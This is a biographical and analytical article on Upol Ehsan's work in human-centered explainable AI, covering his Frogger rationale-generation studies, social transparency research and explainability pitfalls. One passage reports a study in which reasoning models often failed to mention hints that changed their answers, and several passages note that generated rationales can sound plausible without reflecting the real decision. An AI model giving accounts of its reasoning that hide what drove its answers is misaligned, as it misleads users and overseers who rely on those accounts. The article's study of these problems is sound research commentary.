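# Upol Ehsan: career and work in human-centered explainable AI

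## Education, posts and awards

Upol Ehsan is a computer scientist from Dhaka, Bangladesh, who studies how people understand artificial intelligence systems, how much they trust them, and what harm the systems do. Since fall 2025 he has been an assistant professor in the Khoury College of Computer Sciences at Northeastern University in Boston. According to Posner's Northeastern news feature *Inside the project to make AI explainable for all*, he is also faculty lead for responsible AI governance and policy there. He is a Faculty Associate of Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society.

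His field is explainable AI (XAI), which develops methods to help people understand why an AI system produced a given output. A deep-learning model computes its output using an enormous number of numerical weights, which are adjusted during training rather than written by hand. Even the model's developers cannot simply read the reason for a particular answer from these weights, so people in the field call such a model a "black box".

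In an interview with The Gradient, a digital magazine about AI, Ehsan divided explainable AI into three branches. Transparency means building a model whose workings are visible from the start. Interpretability means giving the model a structure that a trained person can probe, such as a decision tree, whose branching questions they can follow to the answer. Post hoc explanation leaves a black-box model unchanged and adds a layer that explains its decisions after they are made. Ehsan uses "explainability" to cover all three, but conceded that many of his colleagues treat it as a synonym for interpretability.

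Human-centered explainable AI (HCXAI) starts from who needs an explanation, for what purpose and in what social setting. Ehsan told Posner that the passenger in a self-driving car and the engineer who built it need different explanations. He also wants people to be able to act on or contest an explanation, and most lay users can do neither with a technical account of which features drove a model's output. He does not dismiss the work on algorithms, but he thinks researchers have given models far more attention than the people around them. In *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024), Ehsan and Mark Riedl, his doctoral advisor at Georgia Tech, argued that large language models make this problem more pressing, because people without AI training now have even less chance of examining a model's inner workings. The name HCXAI also dates from Ehsan's doctoral years, and Posner traces it to a 2020 paper.

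### Before the doctorate

Ehsan credits Isaac Asimov with his interest in AI. He told The Gradient that he had read 47 of Asimov's books and understood them to be about finding the flaws in Asimov's three laws of robotics.

Ehsan took two degrees at Washington and Lee University in Lexington, Virginia. *Commencement Exercises* (2013), the university's programme for the ceremony of 23 May 2013, lists him under both Bachelor of Science and Bachelor of Arts. Both entries record that he graduated summa cum laude and was a member of Phi Beta Kappa, the American honour society, from 2012. His departmental honours were in philosophy, and his thesis, "Beyond 'Just' the Words", was about non-verbal communication and what a systematic understanding of it could add to our understanding of how people interact.

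Sources disagree on the subject of the science degree. Ehsan's Khoury College faculty profile, *Upol Ehsan*, lists physics-engineering, while the transcript of his interview with The Gradient has electrical engineering. Physics-engineering is almost certainly right. Washington and Lee University grouped its 2013 student prizes by department, and the only engineering department on the list is a joint one, Physics and Engineering. The transcript was also produced by speech-recognition software that turned "open ports" into "open course", so it may have mistranscribed the degree, or Ehsan may have been speaking loosely.

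Ehsan first encountered AI as a subject through philosophy. The department had several cognitive scientists who taught analytic philosophy. He initially hoped to build artificial general intelligence but, by his own account, became more practical. His training in two fields lets him read both literatures, while most researchers know only one. He told The Gradient that he uses his philosophy degree every day and that it gives him his advantage in explainable AI.

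After graduating, Ehsan worked in management consulting and then ran a startup, but he did not name the firm or the startup. Some of his clients were using AI across large companies, and he saw systems disappoint in practice despite good intentions on all sides. He said he started his PhD in "roughly" 2015 or 2016, after about four years of industry work, but he graduated in May 2013, which leaves only two or three years. Either some of that work overlapped with his undergraduate years or four years is an overestimate.

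### Georgia Tech and the industry laboratories

Ehsan earned a master's degree and a doctorate in computer science at Georgia Tech. He first worked on affective computing, the study of systems that detect and respond to emotional and social signals. He tried to help children with autism learn non-verbal communication through head-up displays, at a time when Google Glass was fashionable. The project was close to his philosophy thesis but added algorithms and hardware. He then studied how technologies made by people living elsewhere behave in the Global South. He turned to explainable AI around 2016 or 2017, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, was funding the area. Riedl had a project on it that nobody had taken up, and Ehsan took it. He told The Gradient that he had not heard the term "explainable AI" before.

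The thesis has the title *Human-centered Explainable AI*. Ehsan presented the proposal on 21 September 2023, according to Georgia Tech's *PhD Proposal by Upol Ehsan* (2023), and Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Upol Ehsan* (2024) sets the defence for 31 October 2024, over Zoom. The committee was the same both times:

- Mark Riedl, the advisor, of Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing
- Munmun De Choudhury, of the same school
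- Sashank Varma, of the same school and the School of Psychology
- Q. Vera Liao, of Microsoft Research
- Michael Muller, of IBM Research

The date on which Georgia Tech conferred Ehsan's doctorate is missing from this record. Harvard and Northeastern both credit him with the PhD but give no year, so it can only be dated to after his defence at the end of October 2024. In a news item dated 10 September 2024, *AI Researcher Named to Harvard's Berkman-Klein Center Fellowship Program*, Georgia Tech called him the first "Georgia Tech graduate" selected by the Harvard centre, although his defence was still seven weeks away. "Graduate" must refer either to his master's degree, if he already had it, or to a doctorate that the university assumed he would receive.

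During his PhD, he also did research at IBM, Google and Microsoft, where he worked with FATE, the Microsoft Research group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. The timing comes from the biography attached to his April 2024 talk at the University of Maryland, *Human-centered Explainable AI*. The Berkman Klein Center says he "worked at" all three companies, while Khoury College says he "researched with" them. Neither gives a job title or a date, and their wording could describe an internship, a staff contract or an unpaid collaboration.

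Microsoft's list of its papers at the 2024 meeting of CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, includes one that Ehsan wrote with Liao, Muller, Riedl and three others. He has therefore worked with researchers at Microsoft and IBM, but the co-authorship doesn't establish whether either company ever employed him.

The Maryland biography contains the phrase "Throughout my PhD, he has researched", so Ehsan evidently wrote it himself and missed a pronoun when he changed it to the third person. Harvard, Northeastern and Georgia Tech have all published versions of the same text, including its motto that people who are not at the table end up on the menu, so the career details on which these institutions agree probably all come from him.

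Ehsan has also been an affiliate of Data & Society, an independent nonprofit research organisation. He already held that position when he spoke to The Gradient as a doctoral candidate, and Northeastern still mentioned it in 2025. His Data & Society profile, *Upol Ehsan*, lists him as an affiliate but gives no starting date.

### Harvard and Northeastern

The Berkman Klein Center announced Ehsan as a 2024–25 fellow, joining on 1 September 2024, with a project on the harm that algorithms do after their owners have withdrawn them. He was still finishing at Georgia Tech, the affiliation on his August 2024 paper with Riedl. Northeastern also appointed him that academic year. Millar's *Meet the new Khoury College faculty for 2025–26* lists him as a Khoury research fellow in 2024–25 and an assistant professor from fall 2025, while his Khoury College profile gives the first post as "senior research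 fellow". Neither source gives the month the research fellowship began, so it could have started before or after his defence.

Ehsan is a Faculty Associate and former fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, according to the center, which makes the appointments. His profile at Northeastern's Khoury College still lists him as a current fellow, but it also calls him an "incoming" professor and advertises for doctoral students to start in fall 2025, so it was written before he started the job.

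The fellowship's end date is less clear. He was in the 2024–25 cohort, but Millar was still calling him a fellow when the new faculty began work in fall 2025. A July 2025 notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Khoury professor earns Harvard Berkman Klein fellowship to research harms of dead* (2025), describes the fellowship work in the future tense ten months after he joined, so dating the fellowship from its headline would put the start a year too late. Harvard may have extended the appointment into a second year, but it is just as possible that the notice, which passed on a story from Northeastern, was late.

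### Awards and funders

Public biographies of Ehsan mention his awards but give few details. Khoury College lists awards for his work at CHI, HCII (the HCI International conference) and AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, but doesn't give the paper, year or grade of any award. The Berkman Klein Center lists "AAAI" instead of AIES, presumably as shorthand, since AAAI is part of the AIES conference's full name.

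Posner is more specific and calls two papers "award-winning". These are the 2020 paper on HCXAI and "Expanding Explainability", a CHI paper that introduced social transparency, the practice of showing users who did what with an AI system's past recommendations. This links the CHI award to a title, but CHI gives both Best Paper awards and Honorable Mentions, and "award-winning" could mean either. The exact honour for each paper is therefore unclear, as is what won at AIES. The CHI 2024 paper with Liao, Muller and Riedl does not seem to have won either award, since Microsoft marks Best Papers and Honorable Mentions on its list for that year and this paper has no mark.

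The funders are easier to name, though amounts and grant titles are missing. Khoury College gives five:

- the US National Science Foundation (NSF)
- DARPA
- A2I
- IBM
- the World Bank

Other sources support some of these. The NSF's public repository, which holds papers from research the foundation has funded, includes the 2024 paper by Ehsan and Riedl. DARPA fits Ehsan's own account of how he entered the field. "A2I" is probably Access to Information, judging by the acronym and Ehsan's ties to Bangladesh. GovInsider describes Access to Information as a flagship innovation project of the Bangladesh Prime Minister's Office, backed by the UN Development Programme and the US aid agency USAID. Its innovation lab gives grants and helps with product development.

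His biographies also list a Prime Minister's Innovator Award as a fellowship, without giving the year, awarding body or country. Bangladesh is the obvious guess, especially if a2i was a funder, but without a notice from the awarding body, the award should be treated as self-reported.

### Outside work

Ehsan sits on the boards of startups and has served on government AI task forces, which the Berkman Klein Center says were in the United States, the European Union and South Asia. Neither the startups nor the task forces are named in his biographies. Data & Society says he co-founded DeshLabs, a social innovation lab for grassroots inventions in emerging markets such as Bangladesh. He also started Aalor Asha, a school for children subjected to child labour, and still advises it. He led the editorial work on the first HCXAI collection in the computing journal *ACM TiiS*, and has organised a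 yearly HCXAI workshop at CHI since 2021.

He kept consulting after he entered academia, and one job had a lasting effect on his research. A cybersecurity company hired him to find out why its staff were ignoring an AI tool. Employees kept opening ports on the company's firewall and forgetting to close them, leaving far too many to check by hand. The tool recommended which ones to close. Ehsan told The Gradient that it was about 90 percent accurate and that its workings were quite transparent, but fewer than 2 percent of the workforce used it.

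Ehsan found nothing wrong with the algorithm, which the company had assumed needed fixing. The problem showed in the case of a young analyst he calls Julie, who accepted the tool's recommendation to close some ports that had long been open and unused. The advice looked sound, but two weeks later the company suffered a breach, and the ports turned out to belong to its backup data centre, where they were supposed to be open and unused. The company fired her. More experienced colleagues would have known about the ports, but the tool didn't let her see how they had handled similar advice.

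Ehsan is the only source for this story, and he did not name the company, so outsiders cannot check the figures. He says he did the job before he and Riedl had a name for human-centered explainable AI, and that much of the thinking behind the idea came from that job.

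## Doctoral research with Mark Riedl at Georgia Tech

Ehsan moved from assistive technology into explainable AI through a project that no one in Riedl's lab had taken on because nobody knew what it would look like. That appealed to Ehsan, who told The Gradient that he does best with an empty slate. He has given both 2016 and 2017 as the year of the switch, but 2016 is more likely, since he and his co-authors had a paper out by February 2017. DARPA was funding the area at the time, but it's less clear that it paid for this work. In their 2019 paper, the team credits the US Office of Naval Research with part of the funding and doesn't mention DARPA.

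By Ehsan's account, researchers were already working on explainable AI in the 1980s, when they wanted reasons from programs that used stored facts and rules, and deep learning revived the field. Most of the new work dealt with single decisions, such as labelling an image. Riedl's lab had a long history with games, so the team chose *Frogger*, an arcade game in which the player steers a frog across a busy road and then over a river on logs. Each move changes which moves make sense next, so explaining a move well requires considering more than the current screen.

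### The first Frogger study

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward in each situation. An accurate explanation of why it moved left could be that left had the highest "Q value", its estimate of future reward, but few players would find that helpful. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, proposed a second system that produces the sentence a person might have said after making the same move. They called this "AI rationalization" and later renamed it rationale generation.

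The team treated the problem as translation. A translation network normally learns from pairs of sentences in two languages, but they replaced one of the languages with a description of the game.

Twelve players on three continents recorded themselves thinking aloud as they played. They ran the recordings through a transcription service and matched their words to their moves, which gave 225 pairs. The team used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that produces player-like sentences for any combination of starting position, move and resulting position. The network trained on these sentences. Its encoder turned the game situation into a list of numbers, and its decoder turned those numbers into words.

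To test the network, the team held back a fifth of the examples and checked whether each generated sentence matched the grammar rule behind the right answer. The sentences matched 77.7 percent of the time on a map with 25 percent obstacles, 68.7 percent at 50 percent obstacles and 80 percent at 75 percent. Always choosing the most common rule scored between 16.8 and 20.4 percent. These are good results, but they measure how well the network learned a grammar that the researchers had written. A sentence counted as accurate if it fit the situation on the board, regardless of why the agent moved.

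The team then asked 53 adults to imagine living under a protective dome and relying on robots to fetch their food. Three robots behaved identically in a redrawn version of the game, but one gave rationales, one announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed only numbers. Participants ranked the robot with rationales first most often, and its lead over each of the others was statistically significant. One participant said it felt "like a friend rather than a robot", while another complained that it talked too much. However, neither of the other robots gave any reason in words, so the study shows only that people prefer a robot that gives reasons to one that doesn't.

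Several people share credit for this work. Quartz's *This AI translates its internal monologue for humans to understand* names Riedl as the project's leader, while a later Georgia Tech news item calls Ehsan "lead researcher" and Riedl "lead faculty member". The first paper lists Ehsan and Brent Harrison of the University of Kentucky as equal contributors. Ehsan told The Gradient that he drew on the philosopher Jerry Fodor for the idea and developed the algorithms with Harrison.

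### Focused and complete views

In the second phase, described in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues stopped using the grammar and collected far more speech. Their version of Frogger paused for ten seconds after every move while a microphone recorded the player's reason for it. Software transcribed the speech immediately, and players could correct the text then or during a replay at the end. Sixty players supplied over 2,000 pairs of moves and reasons.

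The paper lists Ehsan at Cornell University's information science department as well as at Georgia Tech. *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, an intermediate paper by Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, lists him only at Cornell. His published biographies don't mention Cornell, and neither paper explains the connection.

The team also changed the name at this point, because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses and they wanted a term that placed agency with the person interpreting the sentence.

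They built two versions of the generator. The focused-view version received only a seven-by-seven window of squares around the frog, which was all an agent needed to play well. The complete-view version received the whole board, with a fifth of the squares replaced at random so that the network would not learn coincidental patterns. For the same move to the right, the focused version's explanation was that there were cars to the left and in front, while the complete version's was that a central position would leave more time to react to cars from either side.

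In the first of two user studies, 128 people watched five moves, each with three rationales: one from the generator, one picked at random from the players' speech, and one that three researchers had agreed was the best human answer. Half the participants saw rationales from the focused version of the generator and half from the complete version. They rated every rationale on whether it gave them confidence in the character, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand it. Both versions scored higher than the random sentences but lower than the best human answers. Ehsan and his co-authors concede that the random baseline is low, and that beating it shows only that the output isn't nonsense.

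According to the paper, human players made the moves in the videos that participants watched, and the team fed those moves to the generator. So the participants never judged an explanation of a decision that an AI had made. This hardly matters for testing whether the sentences sound plausible, but it's a serious gap in a test of explainable AI. However, Georgia Tech's news item describes the participants as watching an AI agent play, and Vice repeated this.

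Another 65 people compared the two versions directly, without knowing how they differed. For the questions about failure and surprise, they were asked to imagine a companion robot.

| Question | Preferred focused view | Preferred complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want after a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after an unexpected action? | 18 | 45 |

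Participants liked the complete view because its rationales seemed to show planning ahead. Some preferred the short version because they could more easily work out which step had gone wrong. Each participant used the system only once and could not question a rationale or ask for another.

### What a rationale leaves out

A plausible rationale may not reflect how the agent decided, and Ehsan and his co-authors acknowledged this from the start. In both papers, they wrote that the method trades accuracy for speed so that the agent can talk in real time, and they recommended adding other kinds of explanation where people need a deeper one. Riedl told Quartz that the system predicts how a human would describe its situation. When it produced "Looking forward to a hopping spot to jump to catch my breath", it was imitating how a person had talked in a similar situation, not reporting anticipation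 or breathlessness of its own.

The preference study makes this limit more worrying. In their 2020 paper, Ehsan and Riedl expected the complete view to use information that the agent's algorithm does not consider. If it did, people had more confidence in an agent whose stated reasons included things it could not have taken into account. Several participants also wanted to use rationales for diagnosis. One hoped to find and fix the fault in the robot's reasoning, but a separate network produces the rationale, so correcting the rationale would not change how the agent plays.

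One defence of these explanations is that people often give sincere reasons for their actions without knowing what went on in their brains, and listeners still learn something. Riedl gave another example in MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020). He had watched the Go champion Lee Sedol play DeepMind's AlphaGo while commentators described what the program was "thinking". They were wrong about how it worked, but he found their commentary essential to following the match.

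Zhu, Liapis and colleagues would not have accepted this view. The first axiom of their 2018 paper, *Explainable AI for Designers*, is that "explanation without introspection is not explanation", and they class anything learned from outside a system as observation. Riedl's example works for a spectator, who loses nothing if the commentary is wrong, but Zhu and colleagues have the better argument when someone is deciding whether to rely on a robot. The 2017 paper proposed adding errors to the rationales to see how wrong they could get before people lost confidence. That experiment would have addressed the problem, but the 2019 studies did not include it.

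### Language models that reason aloud

Posner claims that the 2017 paper was the first to make an AI agent think aloud in plain English, and that rationale generation is a foundational concept that "allows large language models like ChatGPT to reason aloud".

The paper's own survey of earlier work weakens the first claim, because it lists systems from 2004 and 2005 that turned simulation logs into explanations and AI plans into natural language. Ehsan made a narrower, more defensible claim to The Gradient, saying that to his team's knowledge, nobody had used neural machine translation this way before.

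The second claim doesn't fit the history of chain-of-thought reasoning, which didn't require a Frogger-style translator. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues trained a model to write out the steps for solving algebra problems. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed in 2022 that large models would also write out steps if the prompt contained a few worked examples, and that this helped them solve more problems. AI companies later used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length.

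The two techniques also differ in when the explanation is written. The Frogger network wrote its sentence after the move, so the sentence could not affect the move. In a chain of thought, the same model that gives the answer writes the steps first, and those steps feed into the answer. Rationale generation is closer to asking a chatbot to justify an answer it has already given. The chatbot can't look up the computations behind that answer, so it writes a plausible account.

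Chain-of-thought reasoning comes before the answer, but it shares the older method's weakness and can leave out what drove the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 percent. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. It is fairer to say that Ehsan and Riedl worked on an early version of this problem than that they made ChatGPT's reasoning possible.

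### "Explainable to whom?"

Ehsan once took a test ride in an Uber self-driving car. According to MIT Technology Review, a screen showed passengers the car's view of the road, with hazards in orange and red and safe zones in blue. The screen was meant to calm them, but Ehsan found that it made the ride feel stranger.

Ehsan's contrast between the car's engineer and its passenger already appears in *Human-centered Explainable AI: Towards a Reflective Sociotechnical Approach* (2020), where he and Riedl argue that "explainable AI" always raises the question "explainable to whom?" Designers have to answer this question early, because the answer determines what an explanation must do, what data they should collect and how they should word the reason.

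The paper uses the Frogger studies as an example. In the first phase, the researchers had only a vague idea of their users, and in the second they learned what users valued in a rationale. Users' comments also suggested that people with a technical background saw the same rationales differently. But both phases involved one person and one machine, whereas most AI systems that matter are used inside organisations. Ehsan and Riedl imagine an engineer whose AI tool recommends how much cloud computing capacity to buy. Buying too little could crash the company's services, buying too much wastes money, and colleagues depend on the choice. Ehsan and Riedl suggest that a technical explanation may not give the engineer enough confidence to act, and that a record of colleagues' views might help.

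Ehsan and Riedl take their method for questioning a field's habits from the AI researcher Phil Agre, who called it critical technical practice. Researchers identify the core assumptions of their field, notice what they have neglected because of those assumptions, make it central and build technology around it. In explainable AI, the main assumption was that explainability is a property of the model, which led researchers to neglect the person trying to understand it. Ehsan and Riedl ask whether the "ability" in "explainability" might belong to that person, or arise between the person and the machine.

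They also question whether an explanation should aim to win the user's trust. Their own Frogger studies had asked people how satisfied and confident they felt. In the 2020 paper, they call this approach viable but doubt that it should be the only one. A tool for detecting fake news might work better if it made users sceptical. In a hospital where AI decides the order in which radiologists read scans, an explanation that always nudges them to accept the order could leave an emergency patient waiting. Ehsan and Riedl want users to be able to voice disagreement because generated explanations will sometimes be wrong, but users can only object to errors they notice, and a fluent rationale gives them little reason to check.

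To put this into practice, they recommend participatory design, which gives users a say at every stage, and value-sensitive design, which identifies the values of the people affected and where those values conflict. They acknowledge that this work is slow and needs support from many levels of an organisation.

The paper relies on argument and contains no new experiment. It bases its claim that an organisation's culture strongly affects whether people act on AI advice on "on-going work" with no published results. It is persuasive as a research agenda, but it left the evidence for later papers.

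### Who coined the term

The Gradient credited Ehsan's work with coining the term "human-centered explainable AI", and the Berkman Klein Center says the work "invented the field". The first claim is much better supported than the second.

Others had already made the central case for human-centered explainable AI. Kirsch's 2017 paper, *Explain to whom? Putting the User in the Center of Explainable AI*, complained that researchers rarely involved or even mentioned users, and called for user testing. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argued that most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves. Tomsett and colleagues, in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), credited Kirsch and addressed the question of whom explanations are for with a model of the different roles people play around a machine-learning system. Zhu and colleagues proposed a "human-centered" approach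 to explainable AI for game designers. Ribera and Lapedriza (2019), in *Can we do better explanations?*, used the similar term "User-Centered Explainable AI".

None of these titles contains the exact phrase "human-centered explainable AI." Georgia Tech used it in April 2019, when it announced that Ehsan would present a position paper on "human-centered Explainable AI systems" at a CHI workshop. That was a year before the paper usually credited with introducing the phrase. Ehsan may well have coined it, though an earlier use could still turn up.

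The 2020 paper's 41-entry bibliography includes a different paper by Miller but not Kirsch, Tomsett, Zhu, or Ribera and Lapedriza, so a reader who started there could easily think the question was new. The paper's new contributions were Agre's method and the attention to whole organisations. Ehsan told The Gradient that, to his team's knowledge, the paper was the first to take an explicitly sociotechnical view of explainable AI, one that treats the technology and the people around it as a single system.

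Colleagues have credited Ehsan as one of several contributors to the field. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), Q. Vera Liao and Kush Varshney describe an emerging research community and cite two works by Ehsan and his co-authors alongside a 2019 paper by Wang and colleagues. Liao has written papers with Ehsan and later sat on his thesis committee, so she might be expected to favor him, but she and Varshney do not name any one person as the field's founder.

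Riedl also deserves part of the credit. He co-wrote the 2020 paper, and in his own 2019 essay, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, he had already described AI systems that help humans understand them as one half of human-centered AI.

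## Research with IBM and Microsoft colleagues

Much of the thinking behind Ehsan's first paper with IBM researchers came from the cybersecurity company's firewall tool, which most staff ignored and which led Julie to close the backup ports. In The Gradient's *Upol Ehsan Interview*, he also said that the company then added a record of what colleagues had done with similar recommendations, and use of the tool rose from 2 percent to 96 percent.

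Ehsan also described the project in *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, a 2021 article in The Gradient. He wrote that the tool had "almost zero to no traction" and that engagement later "shot through the roof", which fits the interview but isn't independent confirmation. The article includes none of the interview's figures and doesn't mention Julie, a breach or a loss. The interview transcript puts the loss at "around $2 billion", which would make the breach one of the costliest any single company has suffered. The transcript is automatic and full of errors, so he may have said "million". His account also doesn't explain how closing a port led to the loss, since that wouldn't let an attacker in. Presumably the company couldn't reach its backups when it needed them to recover.

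According to the article, Ehsan interviewed, surveyed and observed the staff, and found that they avoided the AI because they thought the arrangement was unfair. If the AI was wrong, a person would take the blame, and staff had no legitimate way to contest its advice, so ignoring it was the safest choice. Once they could see what colleagues had decided and why, they no longer felt they carried the risk alone.

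A jump from 2 to 96 percent is too large to be chance, so something about the project probably changed how people worked. But Ehsan describes no comparison group that kept the old version, so we can't tell from the figures which change mattered. He also ran design sessions with staff, and managers may have focused more on the tool while a consultant was there. He doesn't define "engagement" either. If writing a comment counted, adding a comment feature would alone have raised the figure. More importantly, Julie did use the tool and still made a mistake. The company needed fewer mistakes like hers, and Ehsan gives no figures for those.

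### Social transparency

*Expanding Explainability* (2021) turned this idea into a design that others could study. Ehsan and Riedl, at Georgia Tech, wrote it with Q. Vera Liao, Michael Muller and Justin Weisz of IBM Research AI. Ehsan told The Gradient that the paper received an honorable mention at CHI.

The team took the term "social transparency" from research on online collaboration, where it meant making people's activity visible to one another, and applied it to AI recommendations. To find out what users would want to see, they ran four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies. Participants began with written scenarios about cybersecurity, hiring, healthcare and sales, then drew mock-ups of the screens. The workshops led to the "4W": who did what with the AI's advice, when and why. Group-work software had long shown who, what and when, but not why, which the team's design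 included as a free-text comment.

The researchers then interviewed 29 people from six companies. Eight were salespeople, and most of the others worked in cybersecurity or healthcare. Each participant played a seller who had to price access-management software for a client called Scout. There was no working AI behind the exercise, only a picture of a screen that the interviewer revealed in stages:

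1. The AI recommended a price of $100 and listed the factors behind it, such as sales quotas and the cost of the product. The participant named a price and rated their confidence in it out of 10.
2. A summary showed how colleagues had handled the recommendation. Ehsan told The Gradient that only one in ten had sold at the recommended price.
3. Three colleagues' past decisions appeared, each with the 4W. One was from Jess, a sales director, who had rejected the AI's price and made the sale at 10 percent below cost. Her comment explained that it was the pandemic and she couldn't lose a profitable long-term customer.
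4. The participant gave a final price and a new confidence rating.

| | AI recommendation only | After seeing colleagues' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean price | $110.70 | $73.80 |
| Standard deviation of price | $57.20 | $15.80 |
| Mean confidence out of 10 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Twenty-six of the 29 participants lowered their price, and 24 became more confident. The spread of prices, measured by standard deviation, also fell by almost three-quarters. Ehsan and his co-authors took the results as a sign that people priced more cautiously because they understood the situation better. But groupthink would produce the same pattern, since the participants had just read that a director sold below cost. Nobody can say that $73.80 was the better price, because there was no real client to accept or refuse the offers. A version of the study with misleading comments would have shown whether people became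 more confident only when their colleagues were right. The researchers don't overclaim, and describe their insights as "formative instead of evaluative".

The interviews are better evidence of what people would do with such a record. A senior salesperson complained that his own pricing tool gave him a confidence level and "gibberish that the engineers will understand", and said he could use it only because other sellers explained the background. After seeing the comments, some participants trusted the AI less but trusted themselves more. Participants ranked "what" and "why" almost equally among the 4W, with mean ranks of 1.90 and 1.97, well ahead of "who" at 3.03 and "when" at 3.10. A company worried about privacy could therefore probably leave out names and keep much of the benefit, especially if it still showed job titles.

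One security analyst valued the record as protection. If at least one other person had done something similar with the AI, he said, "you are safe", because this "distributes the risk". That would have helped the firewall staff, who felt exposed, but it also gives people a reason to look for a precedent that protects them, even if it's the wrong one to follow.

### "How is this explainability?"

Ehsan told The Gradient that an influential AI developer had objected to calling social transparency explainability at all. The objection has some merit, because a seller can't learn from Jess's comment how the model arrived at $100, and the 4W would work just as well with a model whose workings were completely hidden.

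Ehsan replied that explainability means whatever helps people understand an AI system, and that the system includes the people who use it. He also pointed to the rise in use at the cybersecurity company, but that doesn't settle how to define explainability, since a feature can be popular without explaining anything. His first argument is better. Ehsan and colleagues define an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and a seller has at least two such questions: why the model chose this price, and why anyone should accept it. Social transparency can help answer the second. But the two answers should stay separate, or users may mistake a colleague's reasoning for the model's. The paper makes a similar suggestion, because participants wanted to know where to place their trust.

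A more practical objection is that the company could have included the backup ports in the tool's data. Ehsan answered that a dataset records the past while working practices keep changing, so something important will always be missing. He added that security organisations may not want to store certain secrets in a dataset that someone could steal. The first point is persuasive, but the second applies equally to his own solution, since a comment identifying the backup ports would be just as useful to an intruder.

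Ehsan readily concedes that social transparency has costs, and participants in the 2021 study raised most of them:

- **Privacy.** A record of who did what also lets managers watch their staff. Most salespeople welcomed full visibility, while many participants from healthcare and government services had concerns.
- **Bias and groupthink.** People may copy a boss or a friend, and a profile picture may affect whose judgement they trust. A human-resources manager thought this especially dangerous in hiring.
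- **Too much information.** Three comments are easy to read, but hundreds are not, and a doctor may have no time for any. Old comments may also mislead if the model has changed since.
- **Extra work.** Someone has to write the comments. One participant who worked with oncologists said it was hard to get any feedback from them because they were so short of time.

Ehsan said that the cybersecurity analysts liked contributing because they got something useful back immediately, and that his team found ways to summarise the comments. He doesn't recommend the method when the stakes are low or people don't work together, because it has little to offer there. He has since applied it to cancer care, where the stakes are high and people work together.

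### How AI training changes what people see

Social transparency adds information from other people, but users still have to interpret what the machine shows them. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) tested whether people with and without AI training do this differently.

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues posted the first version of *The Who in Explainable AI* in 2021, with the same seven authors as the 2024 version. VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021) placed them at Cornell, IBM and Georgia Tech. The 2024 version lists Samir Passi at Microsoft, Liao at Microsoft Research and Muller still at IBM Research, so Microsoft seems to be listed because researchers moved there. Ehsan is listed only at Georgia Tech, as he is on the papers with Weisz and Hal Daumé III.

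The experiment reused the three robots from the 2017 Frogger work (one giving reasons, one announcing its moves and one displaying numbers). This time, the robots had to cross a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The numbers were Q values, but the researchers didn't label them or show which action each belonged to.

The participants were 96 students in a university AI course and 83 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. A screening test and questions about their background confirmed that the students knew some AI and the online workers knew none. The groups didn't differ significantly in age or education. Participants watched each robot succeed once and fail once, then ranked the three for confidence, intelligence, friendliness, understandability and whether they deserved a second chance. They had to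 explain every ranking in writing.

The robot that gave reasons came first overall, but the students and the online workers disagreed about the other two. The students' odds of ranking the robot that gave numbers higher were about twice the online workers'. They judged it more intelligent than the robot that announced its moves, although they found it harder to understand. The online workers preferred the robot that announced its moves on every measure except intelligence, where they had no clear favourite.

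Their written answers suggest why. Students associated numbers with logic and thought they could use them to debug the robot, even when they didn't know what the numbers meant. One admitted not understanding the robot's method but was reassured to see "mathematical calculations". Some online workers took output they couldn't understand as a sign of intelligence. "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent", one wrote. They also used the plain announcements in an unexpected way, to confirm that the robot was doing what it said.

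Ehsan and his co-authors call this "unwarranted faith in numbers". The written answers support this interpretation, but the rankings are weaker evidence than they look. The three robots behaved identically and ran on the same algorithm, so they were equally intelligent, but the rules didn't allow ties. The students' instinct was also partly reasonable. Only the number robot displayed anything from the decision process, and a few students correctly worked out that it picked the action with the highest value. An engineer could use labeled Q values to spot an action that the agent overrates, but not to learn why the agent overrates it.

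The robot that everyone liked best may be the more worrying one because its reasons, like the earlier Frogger rationales, could sound convincing without being true. The experiment measured which explanations people preferred but did not test whether they noticed false ones.

The comparison between groups is also limited because students at one university differ from online workers in more than their knowledge of AI, and they aren't yet the professionals who build these systems. The researchers deliberately chose two very different groups as a first step.

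### Explainability pitfalls

The researchers had included the numbers only as a baseline and hadn't expected anyone to be impressed by them. In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) named such accidents "explainability pitfalls", meaning harmful effects of AI explanations that the designers did not intend, such as users trusting a system too much or overestimating what it can do. Posner credits the discovery to "later studies", but the paper is conceptual and draws on the same robot experiment.

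Pitfalls are unintentional, unlike "dark patterns", which are designs that deliberately trick people, such as a web page that opens advertisements when a visitor tries to play a video. A company that showed meaningless figures to make its product look clever would be using a dark pattern, but if it showed them in good faith, it would have created a pitfall. Users could be equally misled either way, and Ehsan and Riedl insist that good intentions do not excuse the designer. The distinction is still useful because a ban on deception would not address honest mistakes. Once researchers have published the effect, it also becomes harder for designers to claim they made an honest mistake.

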